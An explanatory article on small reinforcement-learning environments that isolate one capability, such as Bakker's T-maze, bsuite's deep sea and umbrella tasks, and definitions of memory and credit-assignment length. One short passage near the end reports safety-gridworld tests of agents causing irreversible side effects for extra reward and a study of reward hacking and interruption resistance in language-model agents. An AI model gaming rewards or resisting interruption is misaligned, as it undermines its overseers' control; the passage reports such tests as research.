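# Small reinforcement-learning environments that test one capability at a time

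## Agents, environments and hidden state: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers often train agents on video games or simulated robots. They also build much smaller tasks, some little more than a corridor with a fork at the end, in which they can increase one difficulty while keeping everything else easy. They use these tasks to compare agent designs and find out what each design can and cannot learn.

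The environment is the simulated task. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and the next observation. Most of the tasks discussed here run in episodes, which means the steps repeat until the task reaches a final state and then it starts again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it has observed. Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

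Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so the agent does better by reaching its reward sooner. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

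The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. Regret is how much less reward the agent collects than a reference policy would, usually the best possible one. Because regret adds up over training, an agent that learns slowly accumulates more of it than one that learns quickly, even if both end up playing perfectly.

### When the latest observation is not enough

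The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and the reward function gives the expected reward. The agent always sees the current state. The defining assumption is the Markov property:

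P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

In a Markov decision process (MDP), once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not help predict the next state or the reward. The agent therefore does not need memory.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, also has a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, this probability may also depend on the action just taken. Transitions and rewards still depend on the state, but the agent sees only the observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many hallways look alike. If the robot acts on its latest observation alone, it must do the same thing in every hallway that looks the same, which won't work if the goal is to the left of one and to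 the right of another.

The T-maze is a very simple case of this problem and will be the running example. In Bakker's version, from the 2001 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees a cue that indicates whether the goal is in the north or south arm of the junction at the other end. Each observation is a three-digit code, which is 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the cue, 101 everywhere in the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The correct turn gives a reward of 4, the wrong turn gives −0.1, and either ends the episode.

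At the junction the goal may be north or south, and the observation is 010 in both cases. Suppose a policy depends only on this observation and turns north with probability p. The goal is in each arm half the time, so the policy succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p. Its average reward at the junction is (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95, while an agent that remembers the cue gets 4 every time. Ignoring discounting, the policy's regret is therefore 2.05 per episode, and more training can't reduce it. Randomising doesn't help in the T-maze, although Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it can help a robot among look-alike hallways, because the robot will then sometimes choose the right action where a fixed rule would always choose the wrong one.

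The history of observations is enough to solve the problem. The two possible sequences are 011, 101, …, 101, 010 and 110, 101, …, 101, 010. They differ only in the first entry, which is all the agent needs.

In every POMDP, the full history of observations and actions contains all the information the agent has received. It also has the Markov property, which single observations lack. Given the history and the next action, the probabilities of the next observation and reward are fixed, and adding the new entries to the history gives the next one. We can therefore treat histories as the states of a (very large) MDP. As Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) note in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, there is always an optimal policy among those that take the whole history as input. The actions belong in the history because the same observations can mean different things after different moves.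 For example, a robot that has seen three identical hallways in a row needs to know whether it was walking or standing still.

The history can be enough to act on and still leave the agent quite uncertain about the state. The best policy is then the best one available under that uncertainty. The history also grows with every step, so practical agents compress it. One exact summary is the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given all past observations and actions. Computing it requires a model of the environment, which the agent usually lacks, so most agents learn a summary instead. The part of the agent that produces this summary is called the memory model.

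### The agents that recur

A feed-forward network computes an action from its current input in a single pass and retains nothing afterwards, so on the T-maze it can average no better than one correct turn in two. Designers sometimes give the network its last few observations together, which is called frame stacking. This works when the missing information is a step or two old. For example, the network can work out a ball's speed from two video frames. Frame stacking fails once the cue is no longer among the stacked observations.

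Agents with real memory mostly use recurrent networks, transformers or state-space models, the three families of memory model listed in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026).

Recurrent networks carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from step to step and update it with each observation. The early ones were hard to train over long gaps, because the error signal that adjusts the weights tends to fade as it travels back through time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the LSTM against exactly this decay: its memory cells pass their contents on undiminished, and learned gates control what enters a cell and what leaves it. (A later version added a gate that clears the cell.) The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a close relative with a simpler rule:

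new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

Here the update gate z is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. If z stays at 0.01 along a corridor of 100 steps, about 37 per cent of the original content remains at the junction, and if it stays at 0.001, about 90 per cent remains. A GRU therefore has to learn to keep z close to 0 to hold a cue.

Transformers process a window of past steps all at once instead of keeping a running summary of this kind. They learn how much weight to give each step, so they can access a cue from 500 steps ago as directly as one from the previous step. However, they cannot use anything older than the window, whose size is called the context length, and their computation grows with the square of that length.

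State-space models return to a running summary but update it by a linear rule. In the simplest variants, each component shrinks by a fixed factor λ per step, so after N steps a cue has faded to λᴺ of its original strength. After 50 steps, half a per cent is left if λ = 0.9 and about 60 per cent if λ = 0.99. As Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, a computer can process all the time steps of a sequence in parallel because the update is linear, which makes these models much faster to train than an LSTM or a GRU.

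An agent combines a memory model with a training algorithm, and two training algorithms appear often. One is DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It moves each estimate towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate, which is simple for a short list of actions but awkward for a continuous range.

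Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and it limits how much each update can change the policy. Because it doesn't need to search for the highest-valued action, it works as easily with a continuous range of actions as with a list of them.

Under partial observability, both DQN and PPO use the memory model's summary in place of the state. An experiment therefore always tests a memory model together with a training algorithm. A transformer trained with DQN may fail where the same transformer trained with PPO succeeds, and the failure would not show that transformers are incapable of the task.

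### From earthworms to LSTMs

The T-maze is much older than any of these agents. Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij (2024), in *Rodent maze studies*, trace it to the early twentieth century, when Yerkes tested earthworms in a T-shaped apparatus and Hunter soon afterwards put rats in one. Hunter's rats learned to alternate left and right, but none learned double alternation (left, left, right, right).

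The two rules differ in how much history they require. To alternate, a rat has to remember its last turn. In double alternation, a left turn is sometimes followed by another left and sometimes by a right, so the last turn alone does not determine the next one, and the rat has to remember the last two.

Tolman then found that rats alternate between arms of their own accord. Psychologists later used this habit to test memory, since an animal must remember which arm it just visited to avoid it. A drop in alternation may therefore indicate a short-term memory impairment. Early experimenters also worried about shortcuts, and Husband changed the shape of the arms in a maze made of several Ts so that a rat at the junction could not easily see which arm led onward.

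The review *Methods to Identify Cognitive Alterations from Animals to Humans* describes a common modern procedure that closely resembles what reinforcement-learning researchers now do. The rat runs once and finds food in one arm. The experimenter then puts the rat back at the base, and this time the food is in the other arm. The experimenter can make the task harder or easier by changing the delay between the two runs, without changing the maze.

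Bakker's version replaced the delay with corridor length, and the animal's own earlier choice with a cue at the start. The stated aim was to test memory over long gaps without making the task hard in other ways. Bakker varied the corridor length N from 5 to 70 steps and trained ten agents at each length. A run counted as a success if the agent turned the correct way more than 80 per cent of the time while still acting with some randomness. In practice, agents that met this threshold always turned the correct way once the randomness was switched off. All ten LSTM agents succeeded at each length up to 50, and the number that succeeded fell gradually at longer lengths.

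Bakker also replaced the LSTM with two older kinds of memory, keeping the learning rule and exploration method the same. One was an Elman network, a plain recurrent network without gates. The other was a lookup table with a single memory bit that the agent could switch on and off, which is in principle enough memory for the T-maze. Both failed at much shorter corridors than the LSTM did, and the table failed first. Bakker suggests that the table probably failed because it computes no gradient linking present performance to past events, so it has little to guide it towards setting the bit at the right moment. The Elman network does compute such a gradient, but it shrinks as the events get further apart. The main difficulty was therefore learning to store the cue rather than having enough memory to hold it.

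In a second experiment, Bakker replaced the constant code in the corridor with random numbers. This reduced the table's performance the most and hardly affected the two recurrent networks.

Even this bare corridor tested more than memory. An untrained agent wanders, so it may take far more than N steps to reach the junction, and the gap its memory has to bridge is longest early in training. Bakker called the exploration method crucial for this reason. It learned to explore little in the corridor and a great deal at the junction. Discounting adds another difficulty. With Bakker's γ of 0.98, a reward of 4 at the end of a 70-step corridor is worth about 0.97 at the start, and the values of neighbouring cells differ by only 2 per cent, which noise in the estimates can easily obscure. Bakker therefore used a variant of Q-learning that exaggerates the differences between good and bad actions. Without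 these methods, an agent might well have failed at N = 50 even if its memory worked perfectly.

Later researchers kept the T-maze design but simplified it. Ni and colleagues, for instance, rearranged the rewards. DeepMind's bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes a stylised T-maze.

### Why small tasks, when there are large ones

A large benchmark involves far more complications than a corridor with three kinds of observation. An agent that plays a video game has to interpret images, explore, plan ahead and perhaps remember, and the benchmark gives one score for all of these abilities together. Often that score barely depends on the ability of interest. Ni and colleagues note that two of the most popular benchmarks, the Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, demand very little memory, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent can remember.

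The score can also change for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained agents to control a simulated walker when they could observe its velocities but not its positions. Widening the network from 32 units to 64 and then to 256 raised the return each time, although the positions remained hidden.

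Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), who introduced bsuite in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this affects research. Suppose a team thinks its agent is failing at a grand challenge because it explores poorly. The team builds an agent that is meant to explore better, but the score does not improve. Perhaps the new agent explores no better, or perhaps exploration was never the bottleneck. The score cannot distinguish the two, and finding out through further runs may take days and cost thousands of dollars. The researchers propose small tasks that work like a programmer's unit tests, each checking one component by itself. Such a test might show that the agent cannot connect an action to a reward more than 20 steps later, in which case the team has been working on the wrong problem. At 2019 prices, running a DQN agent on all of bsuite cost less than six dollars.

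## What it means for an environment to isolate one difficulty

A small environment works like a unit test only if it isolates one capability, meaning that its score rises when an agent improves at that capability and stays the same when the agent improves at anything else. The simulated walker of Tao and colleagues fails this requirement because a wider network was enough to raise the return.

No environment can isolate one difficulty perfectly, because every agent has to learn from reward, and some learning algorithms do that better than others on any task. But a designer can keep the other demands so light that any competent agent meets them.

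### Floor, ceiling and sweep

The designer needs a difficulty parameter, one setting that makes the task harder while the rest stays fixed. *RLVE* (2025), which introduces a collection of generated problems for training language models, proposes that each easier problem should be contained in the harder ones. For example, an agent that can sort any list of eleven numbers can also sort any list of ten, because it could add a number smaller than the others, sort the eleven, and remove the added number. If a parameter breaks this rule, an agent may fail at level 7 and pass at level 8, so a higher level no longer reliably means a harder task.

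The designer also needs to know the floor, which is the best average score possible without the tested capability, and the ceiling, which is the best possible with it. At the junction of Bakker's T-maze, the floor is 1.95 and the ceiling is 4. An agent that averages 3.6 has covered (3.6 − 1.95)/(4 − 1.95), or about 80 per cent, of the distance between them. Dividing its score by the ceiling alone would give 90 per cent, but the same calculation would give 49 per cent to an agent with no memory.

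A random agent's score can be too low a floor for measuring a capability, because a policy can lack the capability and still beat random play. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate tasks for which they fix the best policy in advance, so they know the maximum score exactly. At each step the agent outputs one or more numbers between 0 and 1, and its reward depends on how close they are to the best ones. Suppose there is one number, and its best value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. A random guess misses by 1/3 on average, while an agent that ignores the state and always answers 0.5 misses by only 1/4. If closeness is 1 minus the miss, the random agent gets 0.67 and the constant agent 0.75. With random play as the floor, the constant agent would get credit for closing a quarter of the gap to a perfect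 score.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore reward only closeness above 0.75:

reward = max(0, 4 × (closeness − 0.75))

A constant policy earns more than the return of 0 they state, because the scoring rule applies at every step, so the agent keeps what it gains on lucky steps and loses nothing on unlucky ones. If the best values are uniformly and independently distributed, it averages 0.25 per step with one action dimension and about 0.12 with four, their default. Since this average falls as the number of action dimensions grows, part of any drop in reward in a sweep over that number comes from the scoring rule.

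A sweep means running the agent at many settings of the difficulty parameter. A single setting yields only a pass or a fail. Bakker's LSTM agents would have looked flawless in a corridor of 50 steps and unreliable in one of 70, and only the whole curve shows where they begin to fail. Sweeps also show whether the ranking of algorithms changes with difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues compared PPO with TD3 and SAC, two algorithms for continuous actions that learn from stored experience. TD3 did very well in the simpler settings, but its performance fell fastest as they added state and action dimensions, and SAC held up best. If they had tested only one task size, the ranking would have depended on which size they picked.

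### How bsuite builds an experiment

Osband and colleagues list five qualities an experiment needs to enter bsuite. It should be targeted, so that performance corresponds to a key issue in reinforcement learning, and simple, meaning free of confounding factors. These two qualities come close to isolation, and the stated aim of the suite is to "remove all confounds". An experiment should also be challenging enough to push agents beyond their normal range, and scalable, so that it yields a curve over sizes instead of one result. It should also be fast, taking less than 30 minutes from launch to results on a standard processor.

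A bsuite experiment consists of a fixed set of environments (usually one task at many settings), a fixed amount of interaction and a fixed analysis that converts the agent's behaviour into a score from 0 to 1. The amount of interaction must be fixed because even an agent that acts at random will find a hidden reward if given enough episodes. The analysis uses only the agent's behaviour, so researchers can compare agents built on quite different code.

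For most tasks, scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1. As a check, Osband and colleagues also ran a random agent through the suite, and it did poorly on every task.

The suite starts with five basic tasks that any general agent should manage. The simplest is a bandit, a row of levers with different payouts. The others are recognising handwritten digits, catching a falling block, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Osband and colleagues then repeat all five with a single change. In one version they add random noise to every reward, at five standard deviations from 0.1 to 10. In another they multiply every reward by one of five constants from 0.01 to 100.

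This repetition isolates the added difficulty. The agent's score on the plain task already reflects how well it sees, explores and learns, so a drop on the altered version must come from the alteration. Multiplying the rewards by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the errors that train the network 100 times larger. An agent that fails for this reason is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Noise makes the task harder in a more fundamental way, because at a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 pulls on one lever still has a standard error of 1, as large as the whole range of payouts. The design's weakness is that each level gets only four seeds, so a modest drop at one level could be due to chance.

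Scores are comparable only between runs of the same code. According to a note in the repository for *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, one update would change agents' scores. The software index ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived and last changed in April 2024, so such updates have stopped.

### Deep sea, worked in full

Deep sea tests exploration. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) introduced it, and bsuite uses this version. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at every step, either to the left or to the right, so an episode lasts N steps. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and each move to the left carries no penalty. If the agent goes right at every step, it receives a reward of 1. The highest possible return is therefore 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and an agent that always goes left gets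 0.

The rest of the design removes other difficulties. The agent sees exactly which cell it is in, so it needs no memory. Every cell has its own input code, so there is no picture to interpret. An action always has the same effect in a given cell, so trying it there once is enough to learn what it does.

The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right is chosen at random for each cell and then kept fixed. If the same action moved it right in every cell, an agent that picked one action at random and repeated it all the way down would find the reward half the time, however large the grid.

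An agent that moves at random goes right N times in a row with probability 2⁻ᴺ. At N = 10, this is 1 in 1,024. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent succeeds about 9.8 times on average, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.99 per cent. At N = 20, the chance per episode is 1 in 1,048,576, and the chance of at least one success in 10,000 episodes is just under 1 per cent.

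| N | Cells the agent can reach | Chance per episode | Expected successes in 10,000 episodes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 1 in 1,024 | 9.8 | 99.99% |
| 14 | 105 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.61 | 46% |
| 20 | 210 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0095 | 0.95% |
| 50 | 1,275 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹¹ | about 1 in 10¹¹ |

A learning agent can do even worse than one that moves at random. Until it finds the reward, it is penalized for moving right but not for moving left, so it learns to go left. The DQN agent in bsuite takes the action with the highest estimated value, except on 5 per cent of steps, when it picks at random. Once it has learned to go left in every cell along the diagonal, it goes right in those cells only 2.5 per cent of the time. Its chance of moving right ten times in a row is then 0.025¹⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁶, compared with 1 in 1,024 for the random agent.

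The agent needs deep exploration, which means accepting a series of small penalties to reach a place where it can learn something. Bootstrapped DQN does this with an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different resampling of the agent's experience. It adds a fixed random network, called a prior, to each one so that their value estimates still differ for cells the agent has never visited. The agent picks one member of the ensemble at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Eventually it picks one that overestimates the value of the cells on the right, which leads it deep into the grid.

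Osband and colleagues ran Bootstrapped DQN, DQN and A2C (a method that, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly) for 10,000 episodes at grid sizes N from 10 to 50. An agent passed at a given size if its average regret fell below 0.9. An agent that always goes left has a regret of 0.99, so passing required collecting the reward in roughly one episode out of eleven. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well, and its learning time grew steadily with N up to the largest grid.

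Later experiments measured the gap. According to *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), a plain actor-critic agent solves deep sea only up to a depth of about N = 14, even with 100,000 episodes. Random play would find the reward about six times in that many episodes at this depth, so the agent is probably relying on luck. Bootstrapped DQN solves it up to about N = 50, and the paper's own agent, VAPOR-lite, solves N = 100 within 40,000 episodes. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) ran ten seeds at N = 20. DQN never solved the task, while Bootstrapped DQN with priors took about 5,210 episodes and Vashishtha's own agent took about 602.

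### Does the score isolate exploration?

One way to check whether an environment isolates a difficulty is to change one part of an agent and see which scores change. Bootstrapped DQN is essentially DQN with a different way of exploring. Osband and colleagues found that the two agents scored almost the same across bsuite, except that Bootstrapped DQN did far better on exploration and slightly better under noise. They also varied the size of the ensemble from 1 to 30. Larger ensembles improved scores most on the exploration tasks, and ensembles with fewer than ten members could not solve large deep sea grids. This is good evidence that deep sea scores depend on exploration.

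Osband and colleagues trained DQN with three optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into changes to the network's weights. Plain gradient descent did worse than the two more elaborate optimisers in every category of the suite, so a poor optimiser can lower a score meant to measure some other ability. A low exploration score is stronger evidence of poor exploration if the same agent does well on the basic tasks.

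Even on deep sea alone, the usual score combines finding the reward with learning to return to it. Vashishtha's agent first reached the reward around episode 397 and settled on the best policy around episode 602, so the second part took about a third of the episodes. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) separates the two by removing the reward and measuring how much of a 50 × 50 grid the agent visits. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same measure, and its agent visited all 1,275 reachable cells within 10,000 episodes. Coverage better isolates the search for new states, but an agent could visit every cell without ever settling on a policy that collects a reward, which is usually the purpose of exploration.

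### The umbrella task

The umbrella task in bsuite targets credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action earned a reward. Only the agent's first decision, whether to take an umbrella, matters, and a chain of irrelevant events follows before the outcome. Osband and colleagues vary the length of this chain from 1 to 100. In a second version, they vary the number of irrelevant features instead.

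Length matters because each irrelevant event adds noise to the return. Suppose each event gives a reward of +1 or −1 at random, and the right first decision adds 2 to the final reward. With 9 such events, the random part of the return has a standard deviation of 3, and an agent that tries each choice equally often needs about 36 episodes before the difference of 2 equals two standard errors. With 99 events, the standard deviation is about 10, and the agent needs about 400 of the 1,000 episodes that bsuite allows.

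In this example, a longer chain brings both more delay and more noise, so bsuite labels the task with two issues, credit assignment and stochasticity. An agent that fails at length 100 may be bad at connecting distant events or at averaging out noise. To find out which, a researcher could keep the long chain and remove the random rewards.

### Shortcuts, double changes and tasks that are too easy

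A shortcut is a way of scoring well without the tested capability. The corridor in Bakker's T-maze is one cell wide. Suppose a designer made it two cells wide and let the agent see which side it was on. The agent could take the north side after a north cue and the south side after a south cue, then turn at the junction according to its side. Because its position would store the cue, it could earn the maximum of 4 every time without memory, and the score would no longer measure memory.

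Shortcuts can also come in through the agent's design. Before each episode, Vashishtha's agent trains partly on invented moves between cells, with invented rewards between 0 and 1. This keeps its estimates for unvisited cells high, so it keeps seeking them out. Without the invented moves, it solved deep sea in none of ten seeds. But the agent needs a complete list of valid cell codes to invent them. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, which pulls the estimated values of randomly sampled states towards an optimistic number. Its agent solved deep sea reliably up to N = 50 and sometimes at N = 70, and it beat Bootstrapped DQN from N = 30 upwards. This agent must also sample valid states, which Störck and colleagues name as a main limitation because it is hard to do when states are images.

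Vashishtha calls the invented moves uninformative, because they contain nothing about where the reward is or which cells connect. That is true, but Bootstrapped DQN doesn't get the list of cells, so part of the lead may come from knowing in advance what there is to explore, which an agent in a larger task would seldom know.

Parameters that change two things at once are common, and Pleiss and colleagues count them among the main faults of standard benchmarks. For example, in one task from *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must avoid hazards, the higher levels contain more hazards and more kinds of hazard. This suits the benchmark's aim of offering easy levels for comparing today's methods and hard ones for later methods. But an agent that fails at the top level may be struggling with the number of hazards or with their variety.

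Deep sea has a milder form of this problem. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) notes that the agent can reach N(N + 1)/2 cells. This number grows 23-fold from N = 10 to N = 50, so the network has more to learn even if exploration is perfect. This hardly matters for DQN, because the odds against random discovery grow by a factor of about a trillion over the same range. It matters more for the best explorers. When Bootstrapped DQN takes longer on a larger grid, we can't tell how much of the extra time it spends exploring and how much it spends learning values for more cells. A simple control would be to reward the agent 0.01/N for moving right instead of penalizing it. The small rewards would then lead the agent to the large one, and any remaining slowdown would come from the size of the grid.

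A designer can sometimes keep a change in one difficulty from changing another. Pleiss and colleagues vary how often the agent receives its reward by giving it the accumulated total every k steps. Increasing k alone would also hide information, because the agent could not see how much reward had accumulated. They therefore add the undelivered total and the step count to the observation, so a larger k lengthens the delay without hiding anything.

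A task can isolate a capability and still be too easy to separate agents. At N = 10, an agent that explores at random finds the deep sea reward about ten times in 10,000 episodes, and it may well learn from that. bsuite's scoring rule accounts for this by passing an agent only if it gets its regret down in fewer than 2ᴺ episodes, which is 1,024 at N = 10. A task that is too hard also fails to separate agents, because they all get the minimum score.

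Whether an environment is too easy depends on the agents being tested. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains language models to diagnose faulty training jobs, states that an environment should be "neither saturated nor impossible" for the models under study. The useful range of difficulty therefore shifts as agents improve. Deep sea in bsuite stops at N = 50, and VAPOR-lite had already reached twice that size by 2023. A good difficulty parameter makes this easy to fix, since a researcher can set N to 200.

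### Capability and disposition

All these tasks test a capability, something an agent can or cannot do. Other small environments test a disposition, or what an agent tends to do when it has a choice. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) train agents on a visible reward and score them on a hidden performance function that also counts safety. In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. According to the figures in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that pushes the box aside earns 43 on both measures. Pushing it into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, is quicker and earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones, so even a very capable agent can get a low hidden score. A confused agent can also get a high one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that one language model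 got a high hidden score for not resisting interruption because it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

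## Remembering for a long time and learning from delayed consequences

In Bakker's T-maze, the agent must choose an action based on an observation from many steps earlier, which requires memory. The umbrella task requires credit assignment because the reward for an action comes long after the agent takes it.

Remembering for a long time is easy to confuse with learning from delayed consequences, as bsuite's memory test shows. In this test, called memory length, each episode lasts N steps. At step 1 the agent sees a cue, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and afterwards it sees 0 in its place. The observation also includes a clock, t/N, so the agent can recognize the last step without counting. The agent chooses −1 or +1 at every step, but only the last choice affects the reward, which is +1 if that choice matches the cue and −1 if it doesn't.

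Osband and colleagues ran this task for 10,000 episodes at lengths from 1 to 100. An agent passes at a given length if its average regret is below 75 per cent of a random agent's. Random play earns 0 on average and perfect play earns 1, so an agent that guesses for 7,000 episodes and then answers perfectly has an average regret of 0.7 and just passes. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, which had no memory, learned nothing at lengths above 1. A2C with a recurrent network did well up to a length of about 30 and was essentially random beyond that.

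The appendix to the 2019 paper labels this task "credit assignment". Taken literally, the label is wrong, because the only action that matters is rewarded immediately. It may be a copying error, since the entry also lists the same number of episodes and the same scoring rule as a nearby credit assignment task, neither of which matches the main text.

Learning to store a cue is still a credit assignment problem inside the agent, even when the environment rewards every important action immediately. The network has to store the cue at step 1, but the error it learns from appears only at step N, when the cue becomes useful. Training normally sends this error back through all the steps in between. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) studies agents that learn from each observation as it arrives and keep no record of earlier ones, so the error travels back only one step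 and can't reach the moment of storage. The paper's solution is to fix the rule for storing information and train mainly the part that reads it. The resulting agent succeeded almost every time in a T-maze with delayed rewards.

### Defining the two lengths

Ni and colleagues give definitions that keep the two apart. They define four memory lengths, each of which is the smallest number n of recent steps that is as informative as the full history for one purpose:

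- The reward memory length is the n needed to predict the expected reward of an action.
- The transition memory length is the n needed to predict the next observation.
- The policy memory length is the n that a given policy's choice of action depends on.
- The value memory length is the n needed to predict the return from an action under a given policy.

For the reward, with h₁:ₜ standing for all observations and actions up to step t, the condition is

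E[rₜ | h₁:ₜ, aₜ] = E[rₜ | hₜ₋ₙ₊₁:ₜ, aₜ]

for every step, history and action. The current observation counts as one step, so in a fully observable task the reward and transition lengths are at most 1. In bsuite's memory length task, the reward memory length is N because the last reward depends on the first observation. The transition memory length is only 1.

A designer mostly wants to know the policy memory length of the best policy, which is hard to work out without knowing that policy. Ni and colleagues prove a bound that avoids this problem. Among the optimal policies, take one with the shortest policy memory. Then

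policy memory length ≤ value memory length ≤ max(reward memory length, transition memory length)

The first inequality holds because an agent can always pick the action with the highest value. If the values depended on fewer steps than the policy did, picking actions by value would give an equally good policy with a shorter memory, but we assumed that no such policy exists.

The second inequality follows from writing the value as a sum of future rewards. Each term depends on the rewards, the transitions and the policy's later actions. The next action depends on as many steps as the policy memory length, but one of those steps is still in the future, so it depends on at most (policy memory length − 1) steps of the present history. By the first inequality, the value memory is at least as long as the policy memory, so this dependence can't be the longest. The bound therefore depends only on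 the reward and transition lengths, which a designer can often determine from the rules of the task.

The credit assignment length is the number of steps it takes for a good action to earn more total reward than a bad one. Suppose action A gives a reward of −1 now and 3 two steps later, while action B gives no reward. A's total is −1 after one step, −1 after two and 2 after three. It first exceeds B's total of 0 at the third step, so the credit assignment length is 3.

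More exactly, the best action must have a higher expected sum of the next n rewards than every worse action, with the agent following the same policy afterwards. The length for a policy is the largest such n over the histories it can encounter. The length for a task is the smallest length among its optimal policies.

Deep sea has a credit assignment length of N by this definition, because the first move right leads to a reward only at the bottom of the grid. Even an agent that explores well has to propagate the value of the reward back up through N cells.

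Ni and colleagues acknowledge that both definitions leave something out. The definitions use averages, so adding random rewards to the umbrella task doesn't change its credit assignment length, although the agent may then need many more episodes to learn. The memory lengths also ignore how much the agent has to remember and how noisy its observations are. Calculating them automatically takes a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

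### What earlier tasks require

Ni and colleagues estimated these lengths by hand for about thirty tasks. Some of their estimates are below, where T is the episode length.

| Task | Longest episode | Policy memory length | Upper bound on it | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bsuite memory length | 100 | T | T | 1 |
| bsuite umbrella | 100 | 1 | 1 | T |
| Bakker's T-maze | 70 | T | T | T |
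| MiniGrid-Memory, 17 × 17 | 1,445 | at most 51 | T | at most 51 |
| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | T | 1 |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | T | T |
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | T | T | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | T | T | T |

Bakker's T-maze requires long-term credit assignment as well as long-term memory. The agent receives no immediate penalty for walking the wrong way along the corridor, so it has to learn the value of each move from the reward at the far end.

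The maximum length of an episode can also overstate how long an agent has to remember. In MiniGrid-Memory, a grid task, the agent looks at an object and later has to find the matching one. An episode can last 1,445 steps, but a good agent needs at most 51, or three times the side of the grid.

In Repeat First, the agent earns reward at every step for repeating the first observation. The reward depends on step 1 throughout the episode, so the upper bound on the memory required is T. But an agent that answers correctly at step 1 can copy its previous action after that, which takes only two steps of memory. If the agent receives its previous action as input, a perfect score over 831 steps therefore doesn't show that it can remember anything for that long.

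The same trick works in bsuite's memory length task, although Ni and colleagues list its policy memory length as T. The choices before the last step have no effect, so the agent can give the answer at step 1 and repeat it until the end. This policy has a memory length of 2, but its credit assignment length is N because a wrong first choice isn't penalized until the last step. A policy that stores the cue internally has a memory length of N and a credit assignment length of 1. An agent can therefore succeed through either long memory or long credit assignment, and its score doesn't show which it used. A designer can prevent this by withholding the previous action or making every earlier action matter.

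### The Passive and Active T-Mazes

Ni and colleagues designed two mazes that differ mainly in the credit assignment they require. In both, the agent can move left, right, up or down, and it sees the cue only at one place, called the oracle.

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the oracle. In an episode of T = 6 steps, the junction is five moves to the right, and the agent turns on the sixth step. On each of the first five steps, it earns 0 if it is on schedule and −1/(T − 1) = −0.2 if it has fallen behind. On the sixth step, it earns 1 for reaching the correct goal and 0 otherwise.

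The agent has just enough time to reach the goal. If it wastes its first move, it is behind schedule for all five corridor steps and can't reach the goal in time, so its return is −1. The time limit also closes the loophole in Repeat First, because all five corridor moves have to be to the right and the agent can't use them to store the cue.

The credit assignment length is 1 because a wrong move in the corridor brings an immediate penalty and the correct turn brings an immediate reward. The memory length is T because the cue appears at step 1 and the agent needs it at step 6. The ceiling is 1, and the floor is 0.5 because an agent with no memory can walk to the junction on time and guess.

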